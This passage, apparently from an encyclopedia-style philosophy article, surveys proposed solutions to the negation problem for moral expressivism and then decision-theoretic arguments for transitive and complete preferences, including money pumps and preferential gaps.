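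He then explains why ordinary descriptive words do not have the same problem. To believe that grass is green is to have a general attitude, belief, with greenness as part of its content, so there is room for a "not" between the belief and the greenness. If "Grass is green" instead expressed a single attitude toward grass, "believing-green", then "Grass is not green" would have to express a separate attitude, "believing-not-green", and nobody could say why the two conflict. Expressivists had treated disapproval as a single attitude with no parts, which left one place too few for a "not".

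### Being for blaming

Schroeder's solution is to divide disapproval into parts as well. He uses a very general positive attitude that he calls *being for*. Other things being equal, people tend to do what they are for. To disapprove of murdering is to be for blaming people for murdering. Schroeder says that blaming is only an illustration, and that being for avoiding murder would do as well. The division matters because it creates another place for "not".

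| Jon's view | Translation using "being for" |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for murdering. |
| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. | Jon is not for blaming for murdering. |
| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. | Jon is for not blaming for murdering. |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for not murdering. |

On this account, tolerating murder is being for *not* blaming people for it. Disapproval and tolerance are therefore the same attitude toward contradictory things, rather than different attitudes toward the same thing. If being for transmits inconsistency, "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong" conflict for the same reason that contradictory beliefs do.

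The other logical words follow the same pattern. Suppose one value sentence expresses being for *n* and another expresses being for *o*.

- The negation of the first sentence expresses being for not-*n*.
- Joining the sentences with "and" expresses being for *n* and *o*.
- Joining them with "or" expresses being for *n* or *o*.

These rules are enough to show that Geach's argument is valid. Schroeder works through a version about lying, but the steps are the same. The version here uses the first premise about the cat and treats "bad" like "wrong". T stands for blaming people for tormenting the cat, and G stands for blaming people for getting their little brothers to torment it.

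1. "Tormenting the cat is bad" expresses being for T.
2. "Getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad" expresses being for G.
3. Schroeder reads "if P, then Q" as "either not P, or Q", as logicians often do. So the conditional premise expresses being for (not-T or G).
4. The two premises together express being for T and (not-T or G).
5. The denial of the conclusion expresses being for not-G.
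6. Anyone who does T and also does either not-T or G must do G. So the content in line 4 contradicts the content in line 5.
7. Being for transmits inconsistency, so nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion.

The inconsistency counts as logical because these steps work whatever T and G are. "Defenestration is wrong" is also inconsistent with "Murdering someone by pushing them out of a window is not wrong" if the two phrases refer to the same action, but that inconsistency depends on what the phrases mean. Schroeder counts sentences as logically inconsistent only if they conflict under every consistent interpretation of their simple parts.

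The derivation also avoids the complaint that Blackburn faced, because it does not rely on a person disapproving of her own state of mind. Her mistake is being for things that, by ordinary logic, she cannot have together.

Schroeder's account depends mainly on the assumption that being for transmits inconsistency, so that being for two incompatible things is itself inconsistent. Sinclair (2011) notes in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation* that people often wish for incompatible things, and that being for incompatible things may be no worse. Williams's man who wants a drink and also wants to stay in his seat has not made a mistake. If being for is like his desires, Schroeder's account explains why Jon would be frustrated but not why he would contradict himself. To explain the contradiction, being for has to be more like intending. Sinclair thinks it reasonable to proceed on the hope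 that whatever explains the conflict between beliefs will explain this conflict too, but that explanation does not yet exist.

Schroeder's treatment of "or" is also open to question. Someone may be sure that either stealing or murder is wrong without knowing which. On his account, she is for blaming people for one or the other. In a review of Schroeder's 2008 book *Being For*, Mabrito objects that this sounds like a person who does not mind which of the two she blames people for, when she is actually undecided between them. Since the account builds "if" out of "or" and "not", the same doubt affects the conditional premise about the cat.

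Schroeder claims that only a solution of this kind can work, because the problem comes from a lack of structure that any solution must supply. Sinclair rejects this and offers two other accounts of negation. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* instead traces the difficulty to the words "required", "permitted" and "forbidden". It argues that these words contain hidden quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"), which "good" lacks in some uses. If this is correct, the negation problem is about duties and permissions, and may not affect every value judgment.

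### The price

So far the solution covers only a language containing nothing but value sentences. Real languages combine these with descriptions. "Murdering is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "Murdering is not wrong" and "Grass is not green". If the mixed sentence expresses a belief, Schroeder's account cannot explain its conflict with "Murdering is not wrong", which expresses being for something. If it expresses being for something, the account cannot explain its conflict with "Grass is not green", which expresses a belief. Introducing a third kind of attitude would bring back all the unexplained conflicts.

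Every conflict can be A-type only if every sentence expresses the same attitude. So "Grass is green" must also express being for something, and belief must be a kind of being for. Schroeder first proposes that believing something is being for proceeding as if it is true, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do.

This is an odd conclusion for an expressivist, because one of the main arguments for expressivism was that value judgments motivate people and beliefs alone do not. If beliefs are also practical attitudes, it is no longer clear that value judgments and beliefs differ enough for the argument to work.

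The proposal also has its own negation problem. If "The sky is blue" expresses being for proceeding as if the sky is blue, the rule for "not" implies that "The sky is not blue" expresses being for *not* proceeding as if the sky is blue. But being for that is different from believing that the sky is not blue. Someone who has been indoors all day and wants to keep an open mind could be for not proceeding as if the sky is blue and also for not proceeding as if it isn't.

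Schroeder deals with this by having each sentence express a pair of attitudes. The belief that the sky is blue consists of being for proceeding as if it is blue and being for not proceeding as if it is not blue. Value sentences must also express pairs, although for them he can use the same attitude twice. Mabrito reports that the resulting theory handles "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" for a language that mixes descriptions with value judgments, but only with many extra assumptions, some of them not very plausible.

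The theory can cover tense and modal words such as "might" and "must" only with assumptions that Mabrito calls clearly unacceptable. Schroeder thinks "most" is harder still. In his theory, one attitude in each pair has to commit a person to the other, and he finds no suitable pair for sentences in which "most" governs the whole, such as "Most lies are wrong". A theory of value language that cannot account for such sentences is seriously incomplete.

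Schroeder regards these drawbacks as a reason to doubt expressivism. He developed the theory because he thought it was the best one available to expressivists, but he is not one himself. He says the view looks more implausible the more we learn about what it commits people to, and concludes in *Being For* that it "should not inspire our confidence". This conclusion depends on his claim that expressivists need A-type conflict throughout. Horgan and Timmons, among others, reject that claim. If some conflicts between different attitudes are acceptable, expressivists do not have to treat belief as a form of being for.

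## Accounts on which attitudes themselves conflict

Baker and Woods reject Schroeder's claim that expressivists can rely only on A-type conflict, the kind found between contradictory beliefs. They argue that B-type conflict is just as familiar and no harder to explain.

### Conflicts without contradictory contents

There is nothing wrong with preferring going to a party to not going, even though the two options contradict each other. The fault in the traveller's cyclic preferences among three holidays comes from the combination of her preferences.

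Degrees of confidence, or credences, behave similarly. A person with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain should have a credence of 0.4 that it won't. If her credence that it won't is 0.5, she has made a mistake, even though her two credences have the same contents as before. Baker and Woods also describe Steve, who is certain that the United States had a first president but strongly doubts that it was George Washington, and doubts just as much that it was anyone else.

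Some conflicts involve more than one kind of attitude. A person may intend to reach two goals while believing that she cannot reach both. Without the belief, the two intentions would not conflict. Someone can also like and dislike the same pair of shoes, all things considered. This example comes closest to what Schroeder meant by B-type conflict, which was a conflict between different attitudes toward the same content. Baker and Woods count every conflict that is not A-type as B-type, so they also include cycles and mismatched credences, which each involve a single kind of attitude.

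Baker and Woods offer two explanations of why such attitudes conflict. The first, which draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, is that the person becomes hard to interpret. Nobody can say what the traveller wants most or what Steve thinks about the first president. The second, which draws on J. David Velleman, is that the attitudes cannot serve their function. Preferences are supposed to guide choice, and cyclic ones undo their own effects. Baker and Woods disagree with each other about which is better, but they count a case as a conflict only if both apply.

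Both explanations also cover contradictory beliefs, and Schroeder has no better one. He says that belief "transmits" inconsistency from its contents, but this only names what needs explaining. The fact that beliefs represent the world doesn't explain it either, because suppositions also represent the world, and a person can, without inconsistency, suppose that it is raining while believing that it is not.

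Their best argument concerns intention and belief. Schroeder accepts that intending to do something conflicts with believing that you won't do it. If all conflicts are A-type, intention and belief must be the same kind of attitude, whether or not expressivism is true. Most people would find that hard to accept, so it is more plausible that some conflicts are not A-type.

### What makes a conflict logical

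A critic can accept all these examples and still say they have little to do with logic. Some of Blackburn's critics used the sentence "It is raining but I don't believe that it is" to argue that expressivists must find a specifically logical kind of mental conflict.

Baker and Woods think this demand is a mistake, because logical inconsistency is a property of sentences. A realist already relies on the form of sentences to explain why "X is water" logically contradicts "X is not water" but not "X is not H2O", and an expressivist can do the same. Baker and Woods propose that sentences are logically inconsistent when one can tell from their logical structure alone that they express clashing attitudes. A listener can tell that "Murder is wrong" and "Murder is not wrong" clash without knowing which attitude "wrong" expresses, but she has to know what "believe" means to see the clash in the sentence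 about rain.

They also explain why the sentence about rain can be true. If Frank says it, Lou can reply "That's true" without conflict in his own mind, because he is agreeing that it is raining and that Frank doesn't believe it. Nobody can agree with "Murder is wrong and murder is not wrong" without such a conflict.

This answers part of Schroeder's case. B-type conflicts exist, and expressivists can separate logical conflicts from the rest without finding a special kind of clash. But Schroeder also asked which attitude "Murdering is not wrong" expresses, and why it conflicts with disapproval. Baker and Woods say that "not" switches an attitude to its complement. But the obvious complement of disapproving is not disapproving, which is not what the sentence expresses. They admit that expressivists still need a systematic way to assign attitudes to complex sentences. They also agree with Schroeder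 that a theory cannot rely on infinitely many unexplained conflicts.

Incurvati and Schlöder's *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* raises a further difficulty. In "Murdering is not legal", the word "not" changes what the speaker believes. In "Murdering is not wrong", it seems to change the kind of attitude she expresses. A listener would have to know that "wrong" expresses an attitude to tell which change "not" makes, so the inconsistency between "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong" would not depend on "not" alone. This is a good objection, and avoiding it requires an account on which "not" works the same way in both sentences.

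### Assent and dissent

Incurvati and Schlöder build such an account on the logician Timothy Smiley's observation that people can ask themselves a yes-or-no question and answer it, as in "Is it the case that it is raining? No!" This "No!" expresses dissent. Unlike "not", it cannot go inside an "if" sentence, so the two are different, and dissent can help explain what "not" means.

Write +A for assent to A and −A for dissent from A. The theory takes it as basic that +A and −A conflict. It then gives rules for what a person's attitudes commit her to:

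- From +(not A), infer −A.
- From +A, infer −(not A).
- If +A leads to a conflict, infer −A. If −A leads to a conflict, infer +A.

A person can fail to draw these inferences. But if someone points one out, she must accept the conclusion or admit that she made a mistake.

On this account, contradictory beliefs conflict because one commits a person to assenting to something and the other to dissenting from it. This reverses Schroeder's order of explanation by using a B-type conflict to explain the standard A-type one. Incurvati and Schlöder argue that neither order has an advantage, because Schroeder also takes a conflict as basic when he says that being for transmits inconsistency.

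They give "wrong" two rules of its own:

- From disapproval of an action, infer assent to "The action is wrong".
- From assent to "The action is wrong", infer disapproval of the action.

Descriptive words have rules that lead from assent to assent. For example, someone who assents to "John is a bachelor" is committed to assenting to "John is unmarried". The rules for "wrong" lead from one kind of attitude to another, but the rules for "not" stay the same. So if Jon disapproves of murdering and also accepts that it is not wrong, his attitudes conflict:

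1. Jon disapproves of murdering, so he is committed to +(murdering is wrong).
2. He accepts +(murdering is not wrong), so he is committed to −(murdering is wrong).
3. These conflict, because one is assent to a proposition and the other is dissent from it.

Geach's argument about the cat also no longer needs special treatment. If a person assents to both premises, the ordinary rule for "if" commits her to assenting to the conclusion, and so to disapproving of getting her little brother to torment the cat.

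Dissenting from a claim, however, is weaker than assenting to its opposite. Suppose Alice says that X or Y will win an election, and Bob replies, "No, X or Y or Z will win." Bob dissents from what Alice said, but he does not think that X and Y will both lose. So thinking that murdering is not wrong must involve more than dissenting from "Murdering is wrong".

Incurvati and Schlöder add a third answer, "Perhaps!", which expresses weak assent, and use it to explain "might". Someone who thinks murdering is not wrong dissents even from "Murdering might be wrong". Her dissent is stable, meaning that only a change of mind would undo it. Bob's is unstable, because he could come to agree with Alice just by learning that Z had dropped out. This improves on Schroeder's theory, in which, as he noticed, "Murdering might be wrong" and "Murdering is wrong" express the same attitude.

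The theory depends on people assenting to the proposition that murdering is wrong, and cognitivists will say that this assent is simply a belief. Incurvati and Schlöder reply, in effect, that the rules for "wrong" give its meaning, and that these rules lead to disapproval without reference to any fact that the word describes. But a cognitivist who thinks that moral beliefs always bring disapproval with them could accept the same rules. The theory shows how value sentences can have an ordinary logic, which may be all that a standard of consistency requires, but it gives less support to the claim that these sentences describe nothing.

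### Preference rankings

Another approach defines the attitudes expressed by "has to" and "doesn't have to" in terms of a single attitude that already has a theory of coherence. *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist* (Silk 2015) uses preference, and its basic attitude is conditional weak preference. A person weakly prefers one option to another if they like it at least as much, and a preference is conditional if they have it on the supposition that something is the case.

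Silk borrows his formal theory from linguistics. Linguists often explain "have to" and "may" by ranking ways the world could be. "Alice has to help the poor" is true, relative to a ranking, if she helps them in all the top-ranked possibilities. "Alice may help the poor" is true if she helps them in some of them. Silk keeps this structure but treats the ranking as the speaker's preferences.

| Sentence | Attitude expressed |
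|---|---|
| Alice has to help the poor. | Alice helps in all of the speaker's top-ranked possibilities. |
| Alice has to not help the poor. | Alice does not help in any of them. |
| Alice doesn't have to help the poor. | Alice does not help in some of them. |

The third line fills the gap in Unwin's table without a separate attitude of tolerance. The approach also handles "most", which Schroeder found difficult. "Most people have to give to the poor" expresses ranking possibilities so that most people give to the poor in all the top-ranked ones.

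The account must also distinguish thinking that Alice doesn't have to help from having no view on whether she has to. Silk represents an undecided person with several rankings of possibilities, one for each way the person could make up their mind. The person thinks that Alice doesn't have to help only if every ranking has a top-ranked possibility in which Alice doesn't help. If only some rankings do, the person has no settled view.

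Being undecided also differs from being indifferent and from firmly regarding two options as incomparable. A parent who can save only one of two children may have thought it through and still not prefer saving one over the other. But she is not indifferent, because offering her a free box of tissues for saving the first child would not make her prefer to save that child. Silk suggests telling these states apart by how people choose. An undecided person puts off choosing. An indifferent person treats the two options alike in every choice that includes either of them, while someone who finds them incomparable does not.

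It is less clear how much of the logic comes from coherence conditions on preference. Nobody, however irrational, can have a ranking in which Alice helps in all the top possibilities and fails to help in some of them. So Mabrito's objection to Horgan and Timmons, that two states can exclude each other without disagreement, seems to apply here too. Silk could answer that people with opposed preferences disagree in Stevenson's sense, but then that disagreement explains the conflict and the ranking only describes it.

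Coherence conditions matter more for "Alice has to help" and "Alice has to not help". These conflict only if at least one possibility is ranked at the top. For the traveller with cyclic preferences, every holiday has another above it, so none is at the top. It is then trivially true that all her top-ranked holidays are on the coast, and also that they are all in the mountains. By Silk's definitions, she would think both that she has to go to the coast and that she has to go to the mountains. Transitivity prevents this when there are finitely many options. Silk leaves it to decision theory, the study of rational choice, to explain why preferences should be transitive. He considers it progress to have replaced a puzzle about "not" with a more familiar problem, and this seems right, provided that value judgments are preferences. But someone who thinks eating meat is wrong and happily orders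 a steak seems to prefer the option she judges wrong. To accommodate her, Silk would need a kind of preference that does not always show in her choices.

### Taking the conflict as basic

Shiller, in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, argues that expressivists do not need a deep explanation of why disapproval and tolerance conflict. He thinks inconsistency between attitudes has only a descriptive part and a normative part. The descriptive part is that people rarely hold both attitudes at once, and when they do, they feel a tension that pushes them to reconsider. The normative part is that people should not hold both, and if they do, they should feel pressure to give one up.

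Shiller explains the descriptive part by definition. A state that did not tend to push out disapproval would not count as tolerance, just as states that never combined to produce intentions would not count as beliefs and desires. A definition cannot show whether anyone has such attitudes, which Shiller treats as a question about how brains work. On the normative part, he says the norm against holding both attitudes has no further explanation. Every moral theory has some basic norms, and this can be one of them.

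Complex sentences make this harder to defend, because each new attitude they require brings its own norms. Baker and Woods would not accept infinitely many unexplained conflicts, but Shiller does. He points out that people can also form a vast number of beliefs, although nobody knows how the brain does it. Evolution could have reused the same mechanism for value judgments.

Shiller then argues that an untidy set of norms is no evidence against a psychological theory. For example, a strong conviction that it is wrong to torture animals is not evidence that animals are conscious. Similarly, a wish for fewer basic norms should not affect our view of the psychology of moral judgment. He acknowledges that his defence requires expressivism about all norms, including norms of rationality, so it will not persuade a realist. He also organizes the infinite list by a pattern in which every judgment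 has a negation that conflicts with it, and every two judgments have a conjunction that conflicts with the negation of either. This pattern correctly describes the logic of value sentences but does not explain it, as Schroeder wanted expressivists to do.

Shiller's position looks less evasive if cognitivists cannot explain the conflict either. In *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, Pérez Carballo argues that they cannot, or at least not in the way they suppose. He calls his opponents descriptivists because they think moral sentences describe the world. They usually explain the conflict by assuming that it is inconsistent to believe incompatible contents, but this assumption gives them an advantage only if beliefs conflict *because* their contents do.

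Pérez Carballo thinks we assign contents to beliefs partly to reflect how the beliefs already relate to one another, much as we assign numbers to temperatures. If it is 20 degrees in Boston and 85 in Canberra, we assign Boston the lower number because it is colder, not the other way around.

A descriptivist might reply that the content of a belief depends on what normally causes it. Pérez Carballo answers with the example of Lars, who wrongly thinks that cats and dogs always follow each other around. Whenever Lars learns that there is a dog or a cat in the house, he forms the belief that there is a dog and a cat. The descriptivist then has to explain why the content of this belief isn't that there is a dog *or* a cat. One good answer is that the belief conflicts with the belief that there is no cat in the house, and it wouldn't if its content were "a dog or a cat". But this answer uses the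 conflict to work out the content, so the content cannot also explain the conflict.

Pérez Carballo allows that someone may find another way to settle what Lars believes. He also makes the controversial assumption that we can explain why thoughts have contents without appealing to contents. If he is right, though, cognitivists do not have the easy explanation that Schroeder credits them with. This would put the two sides in the same position, but it would not show that disapproval and tolerance conflict in the way expressivists need. Pérez Carballo takes no position on whether either side's explanation is any good.

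### Leaving the logic to a belief

Hybrid expressivists hold that a moral judgment is partly a belief and partly an attitude such as disapproval. They hope to use the attitude to explain how moral judgments motivate, and the belief to explain their logic. *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem* (Bex-Priestley and Gamester, 2023) sets out a simple version, in which F stands for some descriptive property of actions.

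| Sentence | Attitude | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing is wrong. | Disapproval of actions that have F | Stealing has F. |
| Stealing is not wrong. | Disapproval of actions that have F | Stealing does not have F. |

The attitude stays the same, and the two beliefs contradict each other. This gives the negated sentence a state of mind to express and makes the conflict a familiar kind, so it looks like an easy solution.

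Bex-Priestley and Gamester argue that it fails by the hybrid expressivist's own standards. Their example is Connie, who disapproves of actions that do not maximize utility (roughly, overall well-being). When she judges that stealing is wrong, the belief part of her judgment is that stealing does not maximize utility. Suppose this belief is true, but utility is not what makes actions right or wrong, and stealing is permissible. Then her moral judgment is false even though the belief is true. With lying, her belief could be false and her judgment true.

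Hybrid expressivists accept this result, because their view would be a form of cognitivism if a moral judgment were true exactly when its belief part was true. So they cannot assume that two moral judgments are inconsistent just because the accompanying beliefs are. They have shown only that anyone who makes both judgments has inconsistent beliefs.

This objection seems right, and a similar difficulty arises when two people disagree, because F can differ from person to person. If Connie says that stealing is wrong and a follower of Kant says that it is not, her belief may be about utility and his about universal moral rules. Both beliefs could then be true, even though the two plainly disagree.

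Bex-Priestley and Gamester propose that expressivists "sidestep" the problem by explaining what it is to *think* that two moral sentences are inconsistent before asking what makes them inconsistent. To think that two sentences are inconsistent is to think that they cannot both be true. Expressivists already have accounts of "can" and "cannot", and Bex-Priestley and Gamester argue that, on those accounts, nobody can rationally deny that "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" are inconsistent.

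Like Shiller, they think expressivism should itself explain judgments about inconsistency. If the argument works, everyone is rationally committed to treating the two sentences as inconsistent. A cognitivist can still object that this does not explain *why* they are inconsistent. An expressivist who applies her view to logic as well as morality may doubt that anything is left to explain, but one who limits it to morality cannot easily say so.

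### Whether speakers hear a conflict

Most of these accounts assume that calling something wrong involves disapproving of it or having a similar attitude. If so, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound odd, much as "It is raining but I don't believe that it is" does. Jack Woods argued in 2014 that sentences like the one about murder are largely acceptable. He took this to count against the claim that moral sentences express disapproval the way other sentences express belief.

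Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested this on English speakers recruited online. Each participant read 16 sentences in random order and said whether each made sense. In the main studies, half of the sentences ended with "think that it is wrong" and half with "disapprove of it". Half were about the speaker ("I don't") and half about someone else ("Ann doesn't"). The sentences covered murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", so that opinions about any one topic would not determine the results.

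A preliminary study analyzed responses from 49 participants to "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" and "Murder is common but I don't think that it is common". Participants found both much less acceptable than the versions about someone else, and the gap did not differ significantly between the two sentences. Three further studies compared sentences using "think" with sentences using "disapprove".

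| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added after "wrong" | None | "under any circumstance" | "that's my opinion" |
| Participants recruited | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Participants in the analysis | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| "I" sentences less acceptable than "Ann" sentences | χ² = 84.9 | χ² = 44.8 | χ² = 76.8 |
| Gap smaller for "disapprove" than for "think" | χ² = 68.2 | χ² = 33.6 | χ² = 75.1 |
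| Acceptance of "I don't disapprove" sentences | Not clearly different from 50% | Below 50% | Below 50% |

A larger χ² (chi-squared) value means stronger evidence of a difference, and every result in the table has a p-value below 0.001. People therefore hear something wrong with "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it", though less than with "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong". Woods was right that the two sentences differ, but the first is not simply acceptable.

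Some participants may have taken "Murder is wrong" to report what other people think, which is how Hare's amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas. Adding "that's my opinion" makes this reading harder. In Study 3, the gap between the "I" and "Ann" versions of the "disapprove" sentences was significantly larger than in Study 1 (p = 0.002). Adding "under any circumstance" made no detectable difference to that gap.

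Soria-Ruiz and Franzén excluded many participants, which complicates these comparisons. They dropped anyone who accepted more than half of the "I don't think" sentences or rejected more than half of the "Ann doesn't think" sentences. They had registered this rule in advance, and a similar rule served as an attention check in the preliminary study. But it removed 32 of 80 people from Study 1 and 47 of 100 from Study 2. The remaining participants were bound to show a large gap for "think", which may partly explain why the gap for "disapprove" looks smaller. Study 3 lost only 6 of 60, so its participants may also differ from those in Study 1. The finding that "I don't disapprove" sounds worse than "Ann doesn't disapprove" is safer, because the rule did not select people by their answers to those sentences.

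That finding supports a link between calling something wrong and disapproving of it. Expressivists predict such a link, but so do cognitivists who think moral words conventionally express attitudes as well as describing things. The link seems weaker than logical entailment. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén point out that a sentence can sensibly begin "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it", whereas "If Jakob had coffee and no one had coffee" still sounds contradictory. The experiments did not test "Murder is wrong and murder is not wrong". People would presumably reject it too, but cognitivists and expressivists both predict this, so the result would not show whether the conflict comes from what the sentence describes or from the attitudes it expresses.

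## What makes a set of preferences incoherent

Silk left decision theorists to explain why preferences should be transitive. They can prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks options as if by assigning each one a number. It is harder to prove that someone whose preferences break those conditions has made a mistake.

### Ranking options with numbers

The theory starts from weak preference. X ≽ Y means that a person likes X at least as much as Y. She strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. She is indifferent between them if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. Two conditions then apply to all the options she might compare:

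- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Transitivity rules out the traveller's cyclic preferences among three holidays, as well as some patterns without a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If he cares only about taste and has a sweet tooth, he is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

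When the number of options is finite, preferences meet both conditions exactly when some utility function u fits them, meaning that X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y). If preferences meet both conditions, u(X) can be the number of options the person likes no more than X, including X itself. For someone who ranks the coast above the mountains and the mountains above the city, the coast gets 3, the mountains 2 and the city 1. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X's count includes every option in Y's, so X's number is at least as high. If X ≻ Y, X's count also includes X itself, which Y's does not, so X's number is higher. By completeness, either X ≽ Y or Y ≻ X for every pair, so these cases cover all pairs.

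The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would fit equally well, because only their order matters. No numbers fit the traveller's cycle, because the coast's number would have to be higher than itself.

### Adding gambles

Options can also be gambles. Write pX + (1−p)Z for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is between 0 and 1 but not equal to either. Two more conditions concern gambles:

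- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

Independence means that mixing the same chance of the same thing into two options should not reverse a preference between them. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so these preferences violate independence. Many people have similar preferences in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone violates continuity if they would like a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get it.

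John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

We can derive a person's utilities from her preferences. Suppose she prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to the city. We assign 1 to the coast and 0 to the city, then find a gamble between those two that she likes exactly as much as getting the mountains for certain. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the coast, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. Once we choose numbers for the best and worst options, her preferences determine all the others.

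So a person can have a utility function without calculating anything, and no quantity in her head needs to correspond to it. In *Lessons from economics*, John Broome also warns against using "utility" to mean a person's good, which he says has led to mistakes in both economics and philosophy. For example, someone who cares only about her children's welfare can have a utility function that doesn't depend on her own. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use the four conditions to test language models, but a model could likewise pass without storing any utilities.

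### The money pump

None of these theorems shows that anyone *should* meet the conditions. The best-known argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences will pay to end up where they started. The traveller prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. Suppose she has a voucher for the coast and 10 in cash, and a travel agent charges her 1 for each swap. She will swap the coast for the city, the city for the mountains, and the mountains for the coast, which leaves her with the same voucher and 7 in cash.

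| Swap | Voucher | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Coast | 10 |
| Coast for city | City | 9 |
| City for mountains | Mountains | 8 |
| Mountains for coast | Coast | 7 |

She has paid 3 to get back her original voucher, and the agent can start again. The argument makes several assumptions:

- She pays for every swap that gets her something she prefers, and a fee of 1 is low enough not to put her off.
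- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- She does not look ahead, so she treats each offer as if it were the last.

Gustafsson defends the first assumption by arguing that if someone prefers one holiday to another, she must prefer it by some margin, so there must be some fee she would pay to get it. But the assumption that she does not look ahead is a serious weakness. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objects that she could consider the whole series of offers.

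Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard argument. If the traveller knows she will get exactly three offers, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last swap, from the mountains to the coast. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her on the coast, and she would rather keep the city. So she accepts the first swap and refuses the second. She has paid 1 for a holiday she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

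He therefore changes the offers:

1. She can pay 1 to keep the coast and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap the coast for the mountains for free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the coast for the city for free.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers the city to the coast. The second offer is therefore a choice between the mountains and the city, and she would take the mountains. The first offer is then a choice between paying a fee of 1 to keep the coast and ending up with the mountains. She pays if she prefers the coast to the mountains by more than the fee, even though she could have kept the coast for free by refusing every offer.

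Reasoning backwards usually requires people to trust that they will choose rationally later, even after they have chosen irrationally. Gustafsson designed these offers so that the traveller only needs to trust that she will choose rationally at points she could reach without making a mistake.

### Sticking to a plan

The traveller could also decide in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson examines six versions of this reply and rejects them all. If she still prefers the city when she gets the last offer, refusing it means choosing what she likes less. If making the plan changes her preferences, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests they were a problem. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she no longer faces the same decision.

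She might instead say that she cares about sticking to plans or avoiding being money-pumped. Gustafsson replies that caring about either for its own sake is irrational, because by the time of the last offer, whatever she could have had earlier is a sunk cost. This is his weakest reply. Many people value keeping their resolutions, and the conditions on preference do not determine what is worth caring about.

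Another objection is that similar tricks work on people with coherent preferences. Suppose someone receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to their money, but must give everything back and pay a penalty if they accept them all. Each offer looks worth accepting, so even a coherent person seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require accepting every offer, because someone who foresaw doing so would refuse the first. This shows that coherent people need not fall for the trick, though he only sketches an account of when they should stop accepting.

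Real travel agents do not behave like this, but Gustafsson thinks that is irrelevant. He assumes that whether a person is rational should not depend on which offers she happens to get. His argument is therefore about whether cyclic preferences are defective, and does not show that they are likely to cost anyone money.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has asked whether a loss of this kind gives an incoherent agent any reason to reform. The traveller has less money, but she considered each swap an improvement. Why should she give more weight to the loss than to the improvements? Grace also suggests that incoherence can spread. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, seems committed to valuing $1 and $2 equally, and eventually to valuing almost everything equally. She would then have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

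One reply is that this spread depends on transitivity. Only someone with transitive preferences is committed to valuing $1 and $2 equally. This agent's preferences aren't transitive, so she may prefer $2 to $1, just as the traveller prefers the coast with 10 in cash to the coast with 7. That preference gives the traveller some reason to avoid the pump, but it doesn't determine which preference she should change, since reversing any of the three would break the cycle. Grace's question is harder to answer for an agent that cares no more about what it ends up with than about each swap along the way.

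### Preferences with gaps

Completeness needs a separate argument. Someone who prefers neither X to Y nor Y to X may not be indifferent between them. She may instead have a preferential gap, like Silk's parent who can save only one of two children. In an example from Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), someone has a gap between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, so adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer it.

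This person can also lose money. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, then pays a dollar to swap back. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up a dollar poorer. Unlike the traveller, she isn't forced to lose, because she could just as reasonably have kept the album.

Thornley proposes that a person can prevent the loss by following a policy of never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she gives up A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out B, because she prefers A to B, while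 she also prefers B to C. By transitivity, she would then prefer A to C as well. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers for people with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the person with the egg has a gap between the egg and the album, and that the gap remains even if either one comes with a loss of a dollar or two.

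1. She can pay $1 and keep the egg, or continue.
2. She can pay $2 and keep the egg, or continue.
3. She can swap the egg for the album, or continue.
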